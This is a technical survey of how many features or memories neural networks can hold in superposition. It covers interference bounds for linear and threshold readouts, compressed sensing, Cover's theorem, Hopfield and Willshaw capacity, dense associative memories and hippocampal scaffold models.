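Larger networks do not need such carefully placed patterns, because random patterns in many dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. Garg and colleagues use a standard argument to count them. Set each neuron's value in each pattern to +1/√N or −1/√N by tossing a coin, so that every pattern has length 1. The overlap between two patterns (the sum of the products of their activities) is then the average of N random signs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to stray from zero:

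P(|overlap| > μ) ≤ 2e^(−Nμ²/2).

M patterns form fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than μ is at most M²·e^(−Nμ²/2). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for N gives

N = (2/μ²)(2 ln M − ln δ).

About 6,400 neurons are enough to keep all overlaps among a million directions below 0.1 with a failure probability of 0.01, and about 12,000 are enough for a trillion directions. Each doubling of the number of directions requires only about 280 more neurons, but halving the overlap limit μ quadruples the number of neurons. For fewer than about 4,300 features, the formula gives more neurons than a local code would need.

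When the number of patterns M is much larger than the number of neurons N, at least one pair of patterns must overlap by about 1/√N or more, however the patterns are chosen (the Welch bound, 1974). For 6,400 neurons, that is 0.0125. Two random patterns typically overlap by about the same amount, but the largest of the roughly 500 billion overlaps among a million random patterns is several times greater.

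A readout can fail when many features are active, even if each pair of features overlaps only slightly. If every overlap is 0.1, ten other active features could together add 1 to a readout, as much as the feature it is supposed to detect. In general, if no overlap is larger than μ, k active features can cause interference of up to kμ. But overlaps between random patterns are as likely to be negative as positive, so most of the interference usually cancels. The remainder is typically about √(k/N), for the same reason that a random walk of k steps usually ends about √k steps from its start. A network designed for the worst case therefore needs far more neurons than one designed for typical cases.

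### One readout for every combination

Garg and colleagues ask how many neurons a network needs if a single set of linear readouts must work for every combination of at most k features, with strengths between −1 and 1, and no readout may be off by ε or more. They prove that a number of neurons proportional to k²·log M is enough. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features cannot disturb any readout by more than ε. Substituting μ = ε/k into the formula for random patterns gives

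N = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln M − ln δ).

With an error tolerance of 1/2, the 6,400 neurons that hold a million directions can support any five features active at once. Supporting any ten takes about 26,000 neurons.

Better patterns or better readout weights cannot reduce this number much. Garg and colleagues prove that at least a constant times

(k²/log k)·log(M/k)

neurons are necessary, even if a feature's readout weights differ from its pattern. They suppose that N is smaller than this and construct a combination on which some readout fails:

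1. List the response of every readout to every pattern in an M-by-M matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most N. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. For n features and off-diagonal entries below μ, the rank must be at least about log n/(μ²·log(1/μ)).
2. Apply Alon's result with μ = ε/k to every group of M/(4k + 1) features. Because N is too small, each of these groups must contain two features that interfere by more than ε/k.
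3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, shows that interfering pairs can turn up in every such group only if there are a great many of them. There are so many that at least one readout responds by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. Turning on those k features moves the readout by more than ε even though its own feature is absent.

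The proof requires M to be larger than 5k³/ε², which is 20,000 for ten active features and an error of 1/2.

Garg and colleagues show that the k² in the lower bound remains even for on/off features whose readouts only have to be above a threshold when the feature is present and below it otherwise. The threshold can differ between readouts. The bound also covers readouts that pass the weighted sum through a ReLU with a bias (a constant added to the sum), or through any other activation function that rises with its input. Such a function never reverses the order of two sums, so it can separate inputs that contain a feature from those that don't only if a threshold on the weighted sum could already do so. Codes that combine patterns with OR and must never produce a ghost also need nearly k²·log M neurons.

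### Typical combinations

A network that may fail on a few combinations needs far fewer neurons. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers one fixed set of k active features and random patterns. Every readout is within ε of the correct value with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2M/δ).

For ten active features out of a million, an error tolerance of 1/2 and a failure probability of 0.01, this gives about 1,530 neurons, compared with 26,000 for the guarantee that covers every combination.

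With 1,530 neurons, ten active features typically produce interference of √(10/1,530), or about 0.08. An error of 1/2 is about six times as large, and is unlikely to occur in any of a million readouts. But some sets of ten features interfere much more with a particular readout. Among a million random patterns, the ten with the largest positive overlaps with a given pattern each contribute more than 0.1 to its readout. Together they produce a signal larger than 1, so the readout wrongly indicates that an absent feature is present. The network fails on such sets but succeeds on nearly all of the roughly 3 × 10^53 possible sets of ten features.

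Vompa's guarantee assumes that the patterns point in random directions, chosen independently of the features' strengths. The failure probability covers the random choice of patterns as well as the strengths, so it does not directly describe any particular network. But it does imply that most networks of this kind work on most combinations of features. For example, if each set of ten features has at most a 1 per cent chance of failure, then at least nine in ten random choices of patterns fail on no more than a tenth of the sets.

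Noise in the neurons uses up part of the permitted error. Reserving half of that error for noise quadruples the number of neurons required, and the noise still has to be small. Multiplying all the activities by a constant does not reduce interference relative to the signal, because both grow by the same factor.

Vompa simulated networks with 64 to 512 neurons, 512 to 4,096 features and 2 to 24 active features, with 40,000 trials for each setting. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates how often such networks fail. Treating the interference as normally distributed gave a more precise estimate, which was close to the observed failure rates where failures were rare.

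Real features also occur in combinations that are far from random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar patterns. They often occur together, and the overlap then helps a readout detect each one, but it can cause errors in an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July". Two features that almost never occur together can safely have opposite patterns, like the two features on one neuron. A network whose patterns suit common combinations could therefore do better on them than the random theory predicts, and worse on others.

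### Recovery with ReLU units

In a trained network, the patterns are fixed and the active features change from one input to the next. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a result for this situation. In their model, each feature is on or off, and the decoder computes

ReLU(PᵀPx + b).

Here P is the matrix of patterns, x is the list of features and b is a list of biases. Each readout uses its own feature's pattern as weights and subtracts roughly 1/2, which is halfway between the values for an absent and a present feature. The decoder succeeds if the outputs are positive for exactly the features that are present.

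Suppose that each feature is on independently with the same probability, and that k are on in an average input. Suppose also that the patterns have length 1, spread evenly over all directions (a tight frame, in mathematical terms), and never overlap by more than μ. The decoder then identifies every active feature, with no false alarms, with probability at least 1 − δ if

k ≤ N·(1/(8 ln(2M/δ)) − μ/6).

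If the last term is negligible, this becomes N ≥ 8k·ln(2M/δ), which is Vompa's formula for an error of 1/2. Vompa derives it by fixing the active features and making the patterns random, while Ivanitskiy and colleagues do the reverse.

For networks of moderate size, though, the last term is not negligible. With a million features and a failure probability of 0.01, the theorem gives a guarantee only if every overlap is below about 0.04. Even with the smallest overlaps the Welch bound allows, the guarantee would require about 2,900 neurons for ten active features, instead of 1,530.

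Ivanitskiy and colleagues also work out when the decoder succeeds on every set of up to k features. For patterns of length 1, it succeeds when, for every feature, the sum of its k largest positive overlaps with other features and the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative ones is less than 1. The positive overlaps can raise the readout when the feature is absent, and the negative ones can lower it when the feature is present. A total below 1 leaves room for a threshold between the highest readout when the feature is absent and the lowest when it is present.

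For random patterns, this test guarantees success for k up to about √(N/log M), apart from a constant factor. The best-behaved patterns are equiangular tight frames, in which every pair overlaps by the same amount apart from its sign. If M is greater than N + 1, the largest k for such a frame is half of

√(N(M − 1)/(M − N)),

after rounding the square root up to a whole number and the half down. When M is much larger than N, this is about √N/2. Such frames exist only for certain sizes, and there is none with four patterns on two neurons.

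One of these frames holds 50 features on 25 neurons, with every overlap equal to 1/7 or −1/7. The formula gives k = 3. With three active features, the weighted sum is at most 3/7 for an absent feature and at least 5/7 for a present one, so a threshold between those values always separates the two. With four active features, both sums can equal 4/7, so no threshold separates them in every case.

Larger sets can still succeed. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate their model with six active features in this frame, and a threshold of 6/7 identifies all six. An absent feature's six overlaps of size 1/7 add up to at most 6/7, so there are no false alarms. A present feature exceeds 6/7 only if at least three of its five overlaps with the other active features are positive. All six features in the illustration meet this condition, but a set would fail if one of its features had three negative overlaps.

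### What the threshold contributes

The number of neurons needed with a threshold depends on whether the readouts must succeed on every combination of active features or only on typical ones. Garg and colleagues prove that success on every combination still takes a number nearly proportional to k². Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a number proportional to k is enough for ReLU units with a bias to succeed on typical combinations. In any code with too few neurons, some combination produces interference as large as the signal, which a threshold cannot correct. In a typical combination, the interference is much smaller than the signal, so the threshold removes it.

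Removing this small interference matters because a linear readout leaves some of it on nearly every absent feature. In the network of 1,530 neurons, with ten of its million features active, the squared error averages only about 0.0065 per readout but totals about 6,500 over all million readouts. Reporting every feature as absent would give a total squared error of only 10, the sum of the active features' squared strengths. The readouts are therefore far worse by this measure, even though applying a threshold of 1/2 to them almost always gives the correct list of active features.

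Shrinking the readouts does not solve the problem. The limit on total squared error means that linear readouts of independent features with equal variance can explain at most N/M of that variance on average, which is about 0.15 per cent here. A linear readout can therefore have a very low R² for a feature that a threshold unit would detect almost without error.

### Decoders that use sparsity

Each readout so far estimates its own feature separately. A decoder that estimates all the features together can use the fact that only a few are active. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that developed in the 2000s, studies how to recover a list of numbers that are mostly zero from a small number of weighted sums of them. In a neural code, the sums are the activities of the N neurons.

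Basis pursuit, a standard decoder, finds the list of feature strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activity. The method that recovered red and green from two neurons was a version of this for strengths that cannot be negative. Since equal amounts of all three colours cancel, the list with the smallest total has at least one colour at zero.

With suitable patterns, basis pursuit exactly recovers every list of at most k active features, with any real-valued strengths, from a number of neurons proportional to k·log(M/k). Random patterns are suitable with high probability. Like the k² results, this guarantee covers every combination of active features, including those that would interfere most in a linear readout.

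The guarantee is possible because two different lists of k active features differ in at most 2k places, so they produce different activity unless some mixture of at most 2k patterns adds up to zero. For recovery to be stable too, the patterns need a stronger property called restricted isometry, which means that every mixture of a few patterns has roughly the length it would have if the patterns were orthogonal. Emmanuel Candès proved in 2008 that small amounts of noise cause only small errors if the squared length of every mixture of up to 2k patterns is within about 41 per cent of its value for orthogonal patterns. Checking that pairwise overlaps are small can also show that patterns are suitable, but only for k up to about √N.

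The formula k·log(M/k) has the same form as the counting bound, so apart from a constant factor it is close to the best that any decoder could do with neurons of limited precision. Basis pursuit takes more computation than a linear readout, because it solves an optimisation problem for every input instead of computing one weighted sum per feature. It is also hard to check whether a set of patterns is suitable for basis pursuit, whereas the test for ReLU units requires only a list of overlaps.

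| Decoder | Has to succeed on | Conditions | Neurons, apart from constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readouts | Every set of k features | Strengths between −1 and 1, small error allowed | k²·log M are enough, (k²/log k)·log(M/k) are necessary |
| Threshold units | Every set of k features | On/off features | The same |
| Linear readouts | Nearly every set | Random patterns, small error allowed | k·log M |
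| ReLU units | Nearly every set | On/off features, evenly spread patterns with very small overlaps | k·log M |
| Basis pursuit | Every set of k features | Suitable patterns, such as random ones | k·log(M/k) |

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg and colleagues separate linear representation (adding patterns) from linear accessibility (recovering features with weighted sums). Basis pursuit shows why, since it needs only linear representation. A layer could therefore contain features that no weighted sum recovers reliably. The next layer of an ordinary network begins with weighted sums, so it could not use those features in a single step, although several layers together might extract them.

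The distinction also affects how researchers interpret the directions they find in a network. Patterns can overlap without causing interference, because a feature's readout weights can differ from its pattern.

Garg and colleagues show that a code can work well even when its patterns and readouts point in very different directions. A simple version of their construction starts with any code that works well and adds two neurons. Every pattern has a value of 10 on the first new neuron and 0 on the second, while every readout has a weight of 0 on the first and 10 on the second. The new neurons contribute nothing to any readout, so the code works as before. Yet all the patterns now point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.99 between any two, so an experimenter who looked only at the patterns would expect severe interference. Each readout is also almost at right angles to the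 pattern it detects.

This geometry depends on long patterns and large weights. Garg and colleagues prove that if the patterns and readouts all have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each readout must point in nearly the same direction as its pattern, and different features must be nearly orthogonal.

### How much information superposed symbols carry

The same interference occurs in vector symbolic architectures, which model reasoning with random patterns. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* analyses networks that store a sequence of symbols by adding their patterns. Each symbol has a random pattern, which the network shuffles differently for each position in the sequence. A sequence of k symbols from an alphabet of 27 (26 letters and a space) therefore activates k concepts out of 27k possible pairs of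 symbol and position. To read the symbol at a position, the network undoes the shuffle for that position, computes a weighted sum for each of the 27 symbols and picks the symbol with the largest sum.

If the patterns consist of +1s and −1s, the correct symbol scores about N. The other stored symbols add random interference of about √(kN), so the ratio of signal to noise is

√(N/k).

The number of neurons needed for a given accuracy is thus proportional to k and grows with the logarithm of the alphabet's size. Reading letters with 99 per cent accuracy takes about 23 neurons per letter, so 1,000 neurons can store a sequence of about 44 letters. The result hardly depends on the kind of random pattern. Setting most of the values in each pattern to zero makes no difference until almost no nonzero values are left, because it reduces the signal and the noise together. Training the patterns and readouts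 of a 1,000-neuron network by gradient descent did not improve on random patterns.

At 99 per cent accuracy, the code carries about 0.2 bits per neuron. Storing more symbols increases the total information even though the network misreads more of them. The maximum is nearly 0.4 bits per neuron for 27 symbols, and slightly more than 0.5 for large alphabets. In an earlier theory, the maximum for 27 symbols was about 0.11 because nearly every symbol was assumed to have to be correct. If the network stores only one symbol, nothing interferes with it, and the capacity approaches one bit per neuron. The alphabet can then contain as many as 2^N symbols, though about 37 per cent of readings would be wrong because patterns are chosen at random and some symbols get the same one.

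The half-bit figure applies to this simple readout, and other decoders can exceed it. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) adjusts the readout weights to compensate for overlaps between patterns. This helps mainly when there are no more than about N symbol-position pairs, so that there are enough neurons for exact linear recovery. In that range, the network can store graded values instead of symbols, at many bits per neuron, limited only by noise.

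Decoders that consider all the positions together do better still. Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, compared ten decoding methods, mostly on networks with 500 dimensions. One simple improvement is to read every symbol, then read each one again after subtracting the patterns of all the others from the activity, which reduces interference. But if many of the first readings are wrong, the subtraction adds noise. A more cautious method subtracts only the pattern of the symbol identified with the most confidence, then repeats the process on the rest.

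The best methods combined this gradual subtraction with sparse optimisation. They raised the highest reported capacity from 1.20 to 1.40 bits per dimension for small alphabets, and from 0.60 to 1.26 for larger ones. Capacity can exceed one bit per dimension because these neurons hold sums instead of on/off states.

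## How many patterns a network can learn and recall

N on/off neurons can form 2^N patterns, but a network can use a pattern only if it has learned to link the pattern to a response or to another pattern, or to fill in the pattern's missing parts. The maximum number of patterns it can learn to use depends on its connections as well as its neurons, and is much smaller than 2^N.

### Words and non-words

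Hinton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a miniature language. Its three-letter strings begin with w or l, continue with i or e, and end in g or one other letter. Only *wig* and *leg* are words. There is a unit for each letter in each position, so every string has its own pattern. Write w, l, i, e and g for a threshold unit's weights from the letter units, and θ for its threshold. To fire for words only, the unit has to satisfy

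w + i + g > θ and l + e + g > θ, but w + e + g ≤ θ and l + i + g ≤ θ.

As with black circles and white triangles in Thorpe's example, the two sums on the left contain the same weights as the two on the right, so no choice of weights works.

Two extra units, one for the pair *wi* and one for the pair *le*, solve the problem. A threshold unit that receives input from these two and from *g*, each with a weight of 1, and has a threshold of 1.5 then fires only for *wig* and *leg*. In such a small language, this takes as many extra units as a local code for words would. But in a larger vocabulary, the unit for *wi* could also help with *win* and *wit*.

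Such failures are fairly uncommon with only four strings. A threshold unit can learn 14 of the 16 ways to divide the four strings that end in g into words and non-words. The two it can't learn group *wig* with *leg* and *weg* with *lig*. With all eight strings, it can learn only 104 of the 256 divisions.

### Cover's theorem

The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how quickly the share of learnable divisions falls as patterns are added. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, considers M patterns in general position, which means that any N of them are linearly independent. If the threshold is zero, a unit with N inputs can produce

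C(M, N) = 2·[1 + (M − 1) + (M − 1 choose 2) + … + (M − 1 choose N − 1)]

of the 2^M possible lists of yes/no answers.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Suppose that a threshold unit's flat cut gives the right answers for M patterns, and add one more pattern. If the cut can pass exactly through the new pattern without changing the old answers, a slight tilt puts the pattern on either side, and the old list of answers extends to two new ones. Otherwise it extends to only one. Forcing the cut through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(M, N − 1) lists extend in both ways. Therefore

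C(M + 1, N) = C(M, N) + C(M, N − 1).

A single pattern allows two answers, and applying the rule repeatedly from there gives Cover's formula.

A threshold unit with N inputs can learn any list of answers to N patterns, but only half of the possible lists for 2N patterns. For large N, the fraction it can learn falls sharply around 2N patterns. With 100 inputs, a unit can learn all but about 2 in 100,000 of the possible lists for 150 patterns, half of them for 200, and fewer than one in a thousand for 250. If random patterns with random answers arrive one at a time, the number the unit can learn has the same distribution as the number of coin tosses needed to get N heads, which averages 2N. Cover therefore puts the unit's capacity at two patterns per adjustable weight.

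An adjustable threshold counts as one more weight. The four strings that end in g involve two binary choices, so with the threshold there are three weights, and the formula correctly gives C(4, 3) = 14. For all eight strings, the formula gives C(8, 4) = 128, but the actual number is 104. The formula overcounts because the corners of a cube are not in general position, which can only reduce the number of learnable divisions.

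A threshold unit can still pick out any single on/off pattern from all the others, but it cannot learn arbitrary answers to many more than 2N patterns. Cover also found that when N is large, a unit that has learned fewer than 2N arbitrary answers can nearly always be adjusted to give either answer to a new pattern while keeping all its old answers, so the old answers almost never determine the new one.

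### Units that serve sets of words

Cover's limit applies to one unit, and a network with an added layer can do more. Hinton and colleagues examine the hardest case for distributed codes, an arbitrary mapping from the spelling of words to their meanings. Their network has a bottom layer for letters at particular positions in a word and a top layer for sememes, or elements of meaning. In a local version, the middle layer has one unit per word. In the distributed version, each middle unit responds to a set of words, such as those that start with certain letters, and sends input to every sememe that occurs in the meaning of any word in the set.

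When the input is *cat*, every middle unit whose set contains *cat* becomes active. A sememe unit becomes active only if it receives input from all of these middle units. The sememes of *cat* always do. A wrong sememe does only if each active middle unit's set also contains another word with that sememe.

Let each word activate u middle units, let each middle unit serve w words, and let p be the share of words whose meaning includes a given sememe. The chance that none of a unit's other w − 1 words has the sememe is (1 − p)^(w−1). The chance that a wrong sememe gets input from all u active units is therefore

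(1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u.

With u = 10, w = 40 and p = 0.01, each unit has about a 32 per cent chance of supporting a wrong sememe, but the chance that all ten of a word's units do so is only 1.3 × 10^−5. If there were 1,000 sememes, about one word in 80 would get a wrong sememe. Each word uses ten units and each unit serves 40 words, so 1,000 middle units can serve 4,000 words.

Errors increase quickly beyond that. With 80 words per unit, the chance of a given false sememe is 0.0024, which gives more than two false sememes per word. With 160, the chance is 0.10. The scheme also depends on each sememe occurring in only a small fraction of words. If each occurred in a tenth of all words, 40 words per unit would give a false-positive rate of about 85 per cent.

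Hinton and colleagues also trained a small version with 20 middle units and 20 words. A local code would also have needed only 20 middle units, so the simulation is not evidence about capacity, but it shows how losing a unit affects a distributed code. The intact network produced the correct meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. After the researchers removed one middle unit, the network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, spread over several words, whereas a local code would have lost one word completely. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced exactly the meaning of another word, because connections between the sememe units pulled a damaged meaning towards the nearest familiar one.

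### Recall in Hopfield networks

In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield based a memory model on this kind of clean-up. Each neuron in a Hopfield network is either +1 or −1 and is connected to all the others. The weight between two neurons is the product of their values in each stored pattern, summed over all M patterns and divided by N. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged version and updates one neuron at a time, setting each to the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs.

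The overlap m1 between the current state and the first pattern is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated patterns. Each stored pattern pushes every neuron towards that neuron's value in the pattern, with a strength equal to the pattern's overlap with the current state, so the network usually settles into the pattern that best matches its starting state. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) describes a simulation in which 400 neurons store 18 random patterns. Flipping 28 per cent of the neurons in one pattern reduced its overlap to 0.44, and the network restored it completely.

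Updates cannot go round in circles, because apart from a constant the quantity

E = −(N/2)·(m1² + m2² + … + mM²),

called the energy, never rises. This holds because the weight from one neuron to another equals the weight in the other direction. But the energy also has low points that nobody stored. For example, if every neuron takes the majority value of three stored patterns, the resulting state overlaps each of them by about 1/2 and can be stable. Hinton and colleagues compare states of this kind to confabulations, false memories that feel the same as real ones.

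Interference between patterns limits how many the network can store. When the network's state matches one pattern exactly, that pattern pushes each neuron in the right direction with strength 1, and the other patterns add a random push with variance M/N. At M = 0.138N, where recall breaks down, this random push would reverse only about 0.4 per cent of the neurons. But each wrong neuron changes the input to all the others, so the errors cause further errors.

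Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, took this feedback into account with methods from the physics of disordered magnets. In the version of their equations that Dehghani gives, feedback multiplies the variance of the random push by a factor r. The overlap m that the network settles at then has to satisfy

m = erf(m/√(2rM/N)),

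where erf is the error function, which here converts the ratio of signal to noise into the share of right neurons minus the share of wrong ones. The factor is r = 1/(1 − C)², where C measures how much the neurons respond to a small change in their input. C depends in turn on m and r. Writing y for m/√(2rM/N) and combining the equations gives

M/N = ½·[erf(y)/y − (2/√π)·e^(−y²)]².

The right-hand side has a maximum of about 0.138, at y ≈ 1.51. With more than 0.138N patterns, the only solution left is m = 0, which means no recall. At the limit, m is 0.967, so only 1.6 per cent of the neurons are wrong. Feedback has by then increased the variance of the random push by about half. *Content Addressable Memory Without Catastrophic Forgetting by Heteroassociation with a Fixed Scaffold* (Sharma, Chandra and Fiete, 2022) calls this drop from nearly perfect recall to none a memory cliff, because adding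 patterns beyond the limit destroys the old ones too.

The limit depends on what counts as success. With 1,000 neurons, the network can store 138 patterns if small errors are acceptable. If each stored pattern must have a 99 per cent chance of giving every neuron the correct input, the limit is about 55. Amit and colleagues found that the stored patterns are the states of lowest energy only when there are fewer than 0.05N of them, or 50 in this network, although they remain stable up to 138.

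A better learning rule lets the network store more patterns, but the maximum still grows only in proportion to N. Sharma and colleagues describe a rule that stores up to N linearly independent patterns, although beyond N/2 the network can no longer correct errors in them. Cover's theorem limits any rule to about 2N random patterns, because each neuron is a threshold unit that has to give the right output for every stored pattern. Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from the amount of information the synapses can hold. N neurons have at most N² synapses, each of which holds a few bits. An arbitrary pattern takes about N bits to describe, so the synapses have room for a number of patterns proportional to N.

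### Sparse patterns

Since the synapses limit the total information a network can store, it can store more patterns if each contains less. In 1969, David Willshaw and colleagues described a simple network of this kind, which associates patterns on N input units with patterns on N output units through synapses that are either on or off. Storing a pair of patterns turns on every synapse from an active input unit to an active output unit. To recall the output, the network activates the input pattern, and an output unit fires only if its synapses from all the active input units are on.

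McClelland, in *Resource Requirements of Standard and Programmable Nets*, works out the capacity. Let k be the number of active units in each pattern. Storing one pair turns on a given synapse with probability k²/N², so after M pairs the synapse is on with probability

P = 1 − (1 − k²/N²)^M.

The right output units always fire. A wrong one fires only if all k of its synapses from active inputs happen to be on, which has probability P^k. If the network may turn on one wrong unit per recall on average, P^k can be as large as 1/N. When k = log2(N), this means that half of all synapses may be on, and the number of pairs is

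M ≈ 0.69·N²/k².

With 1,000 units in each layer and ten active, the network can store about 7,000 pairs, compared with 1,000 for a local code on the input units.

According to Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, Günther Palm showed in 1980 that capacity is greatest when about log2(N) units are active. McClelland's formula for 1,000 units shows in what sense this is true:

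| Active units (k) | Pairs stored | Bits to specify one pattern | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12,200 | 35 | 430,000 |
| 8 | 8,600 | 64 | 550,000 |
| 10 | 7,000 | 78 | 540,000 |
| 20 | 3,100 | 138 | 420,000 |
| 50 | 820 | 282 | 230,000 |

The number of pairs is greatest at about four active units, but each pattern then contains little information, and one wrong unit is a serious error when only four should be on. The total information is greatest at eight active units and only slightly lower at ten, which is close to log2(1,000).

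Recognising a pattern as familiar takes less information than reproducing it. Sacramento and Wichert (2012), in *Binary Willshaw learning yields high synaptic capacity for long-term familiarity memory*, use the same learning rule in a single population and call a pattern familiar if all the synapses between its active neurons are on. Such a network never misses a stored pattern. If it is allowed to mistake 1 per cent of new patterns for old ones, it can recognise about 0.04N² patterns. It can recognise the most patterns when each has five active neurons, whatever the size of the network.

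For 1,000 neurons (or 1,000 units in each layer of the Willshaw network), the capacities compare as follows:

| Network | Patterns | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hopfield, dense random patterns | 138 | 1.6 per cent of neurons wrong |
| Local code on the input units | 1,000 | None |
| Willshaw, 10 active units | 7,000 | One extra unit per recall on average |
| Willshaw rule for familiarity, 5 active neurons | 40,000 | 1 per cent of new patterns seem familiar |

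The Willshaw network stores 50 times as many patterns as the Hopfield network, but only about four times as much information.

These figures are for networks in which every unit connects to every other, or at least to every unit in the next layer. McClelland notes that a brain neuron has perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 connections, which limits capacity no matter how many neurons there are. If the connections are random and the error rates low, 1,000 connections per unit allow only about 150 patterns, and 10,000 allow about 15,000. Relay layers can get around this limit, but they require many more units. To store a million pairs of patterns with 1,000 active units each, McClelland's design needs two billion relay units if each has 1,000 connections. He estimates that these would take up about a fifth of the human cortex.

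### Dense associative memories

Another way to increase capacity is to use a dense associative memory, which Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield introduced in 2016. It replaces the squares in the energy with a higher power q or an exponential. According to *Dynamical Properties of Dense Associative Memory* (2025), this reduces interference by suppressing the weaker overlaps during recall.

For example, suppose one stored pattern has an overlap of 60 and another has an overlap of 20, where overlap is the number of matching neurons minus the number of mismatches. Each pattern pushes on a neuron in proportion to its overlap raised to the power q − 1. In a Hopfield network, where q = 2, the first pattern pushes three times as hard as the second. The ratio rises to nine with q = 3 and to 243 with q = 6.

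The same rule gives the capacity, apart from constant factors. The right pattern has an overlap of N and pushes with strength N^(q−1). Unrelated patterns have overlaps of about √N, and M of them add up to a random push of about √M·N^((q−1)/2). The right pattern therefore prevails as long as

M is small compared with N^(q−1).

The number of patterns the network can recall is proportional to N when the power q is 2, as in a Hopfield network. When q is 4, a network of 100 neurons can recall on the order of a million patterns. If an exponential replaces the power, the number of patterns grows exponentially with N.

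A dense associative memory stays within the information limit because it needs more than N² synapses. With q = 3, the energy contains products of three neurons' values, so a direct implementation would need synapses that each connect three neurons. Krotov and Hopfield (2020) show that ordinary synapses are enough if the network has a second, hidden layer. Each hidden neuron stores one pattern in its synapses to the N original neurons. It measures how well the current state matches that pattern, passes the result through a steep function, and pushes the original neurons towards the pattern.

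Krotov and Hopfield state that a network like this can never store more memories than it has hidden neurons, even if the power or exponential would otherwise allow more. Storing a million memories on 100 neurons therefore takes a million hidden neurons and 100 million connected pairs of neurons. The capacity is exponential only if the hidden neurons are not counted. During recall, one hidden neuron becomes strongly active and the rest stay quiet, so the hidden layer is a local code with winner-takes-all competition, much like the second layer of a Hamming network.

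### Exponentially many stable states

Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham (2026), in *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity*, remove the competition from the hidden layer. Their hidden neurons are threshold units, and any number of them can be active together. If the network has H hidden neurons and many more visible ones, with random weights between the layers, all 2^H patterns of the hidden layer are stable.

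This works because each hidden neuron has its own random pattern of visible neurons, and in a large visible layer these patterns are nearly orthogonal. An active hidden neuron adds its pattern to the visible layer, which sends back an input of about 1 to that neuron and about 0 to the others. With a threshold of 1/2, each hidden neuron keeps its current state. For H hidden and V visible neurons, the typical error in this input is at most about √(H/V). With 50 hidden neurons and 5,000 visible ones, the error is about 0.1, and at most about 2 in 100,000 of the 10^15 hidden patterns are unstable.

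The hidden neurons behave like 50 independent switches, which have 2^50 possible settings. The corresponding visible patterns are all sums of the same 50 patterns, so the network cannot store an arbitrary list of 2^50 visible patterns, but it can learn the 50 patterns from data. Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues trained a network with 784 visible and 50 hidden neurons on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The images ended up in 57,913 different stable states, and a classifier correctly identified 98 per cent of the recalled digits. In a larger network with 500 hidden neurons, 50,000 colour photographs ended up in 49,982 different states, but the recalled pictures were much poorer. A classifier identified 56 per cent of the recalled test photographs, compared with 88 per cent of the originals.

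Probably not all of this is memory in the usual sense. The digit network has only 39,200 different weights, fewer than one per image, so it can hardly store a separate record of each. It has learned a set of shared components, and the state of the hidden layer describes an image in 50 bits. New digits also settle into stable states that resemble them. Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues reasonably present this as generalisation, but it also means that reaching a stable state from an image does not show that the network was trained on that image.

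Other networks can store exponentially many patterns if the patterns are specially chosen. *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* describes ordinary Hopfield networks, with synapses only between pairs of neurons, that store exponentially many patterns and correct errors in them. The patterns follow a common rule, and a network can learn all of them from a vanishingly small fraction of them. This does not violate the information limit, because the synapses need to store only the rule. For the same reason, the method does not help with unrelated patterns. Krotov and Hopfield make this objection to an earlier exponential network by Rishidev Chaudhuri and Ila Fiete, which also requires specially designed patterns.

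### A scaffold for arbitrary memories

Structured patterns can still help a network store arbitrary memories if they serve as labels for those memories. Sharma and colleagues built a network around this idea in 2022. *Episodic and associative memory from spatial scaffolds in the hippocampus* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) developed it into a model of the hippocampus, a brain region essential for remembering events and places. In this model, the labels come from grid cells, neurons in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves.

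Grid cells form separate modules, and in the model each module is in one of a fixed number of states at a time. Ten modules with 100 states each have 100^10 = 10^20 combined states. The grid cells connect to hippocampal cells through fixed random weights, and the hippocampal cells connect back through learned weights. Chandra and colleagues call this part of the circuit the scaffold. They show that with enough hippocampal cells, every combined state is stable and the scaffold restores it after a disturbance. The number of hippocampal cells needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules, so about 1,000 are enough for all 10^20 states.

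The circuit can make every state stable by visiting only a run of neighbouring states. The length of this run need only be proportional to the number of modules times the number of states in the largest module. For ten modules of 100 states each, that is of the order of 1,000 states out of 10^20. This depends on the regular structure of the grid code. When Chandra and colleagues replaced the grid states with equally sparse random patterns, learning some states did almost nothing to stabilise the rest.

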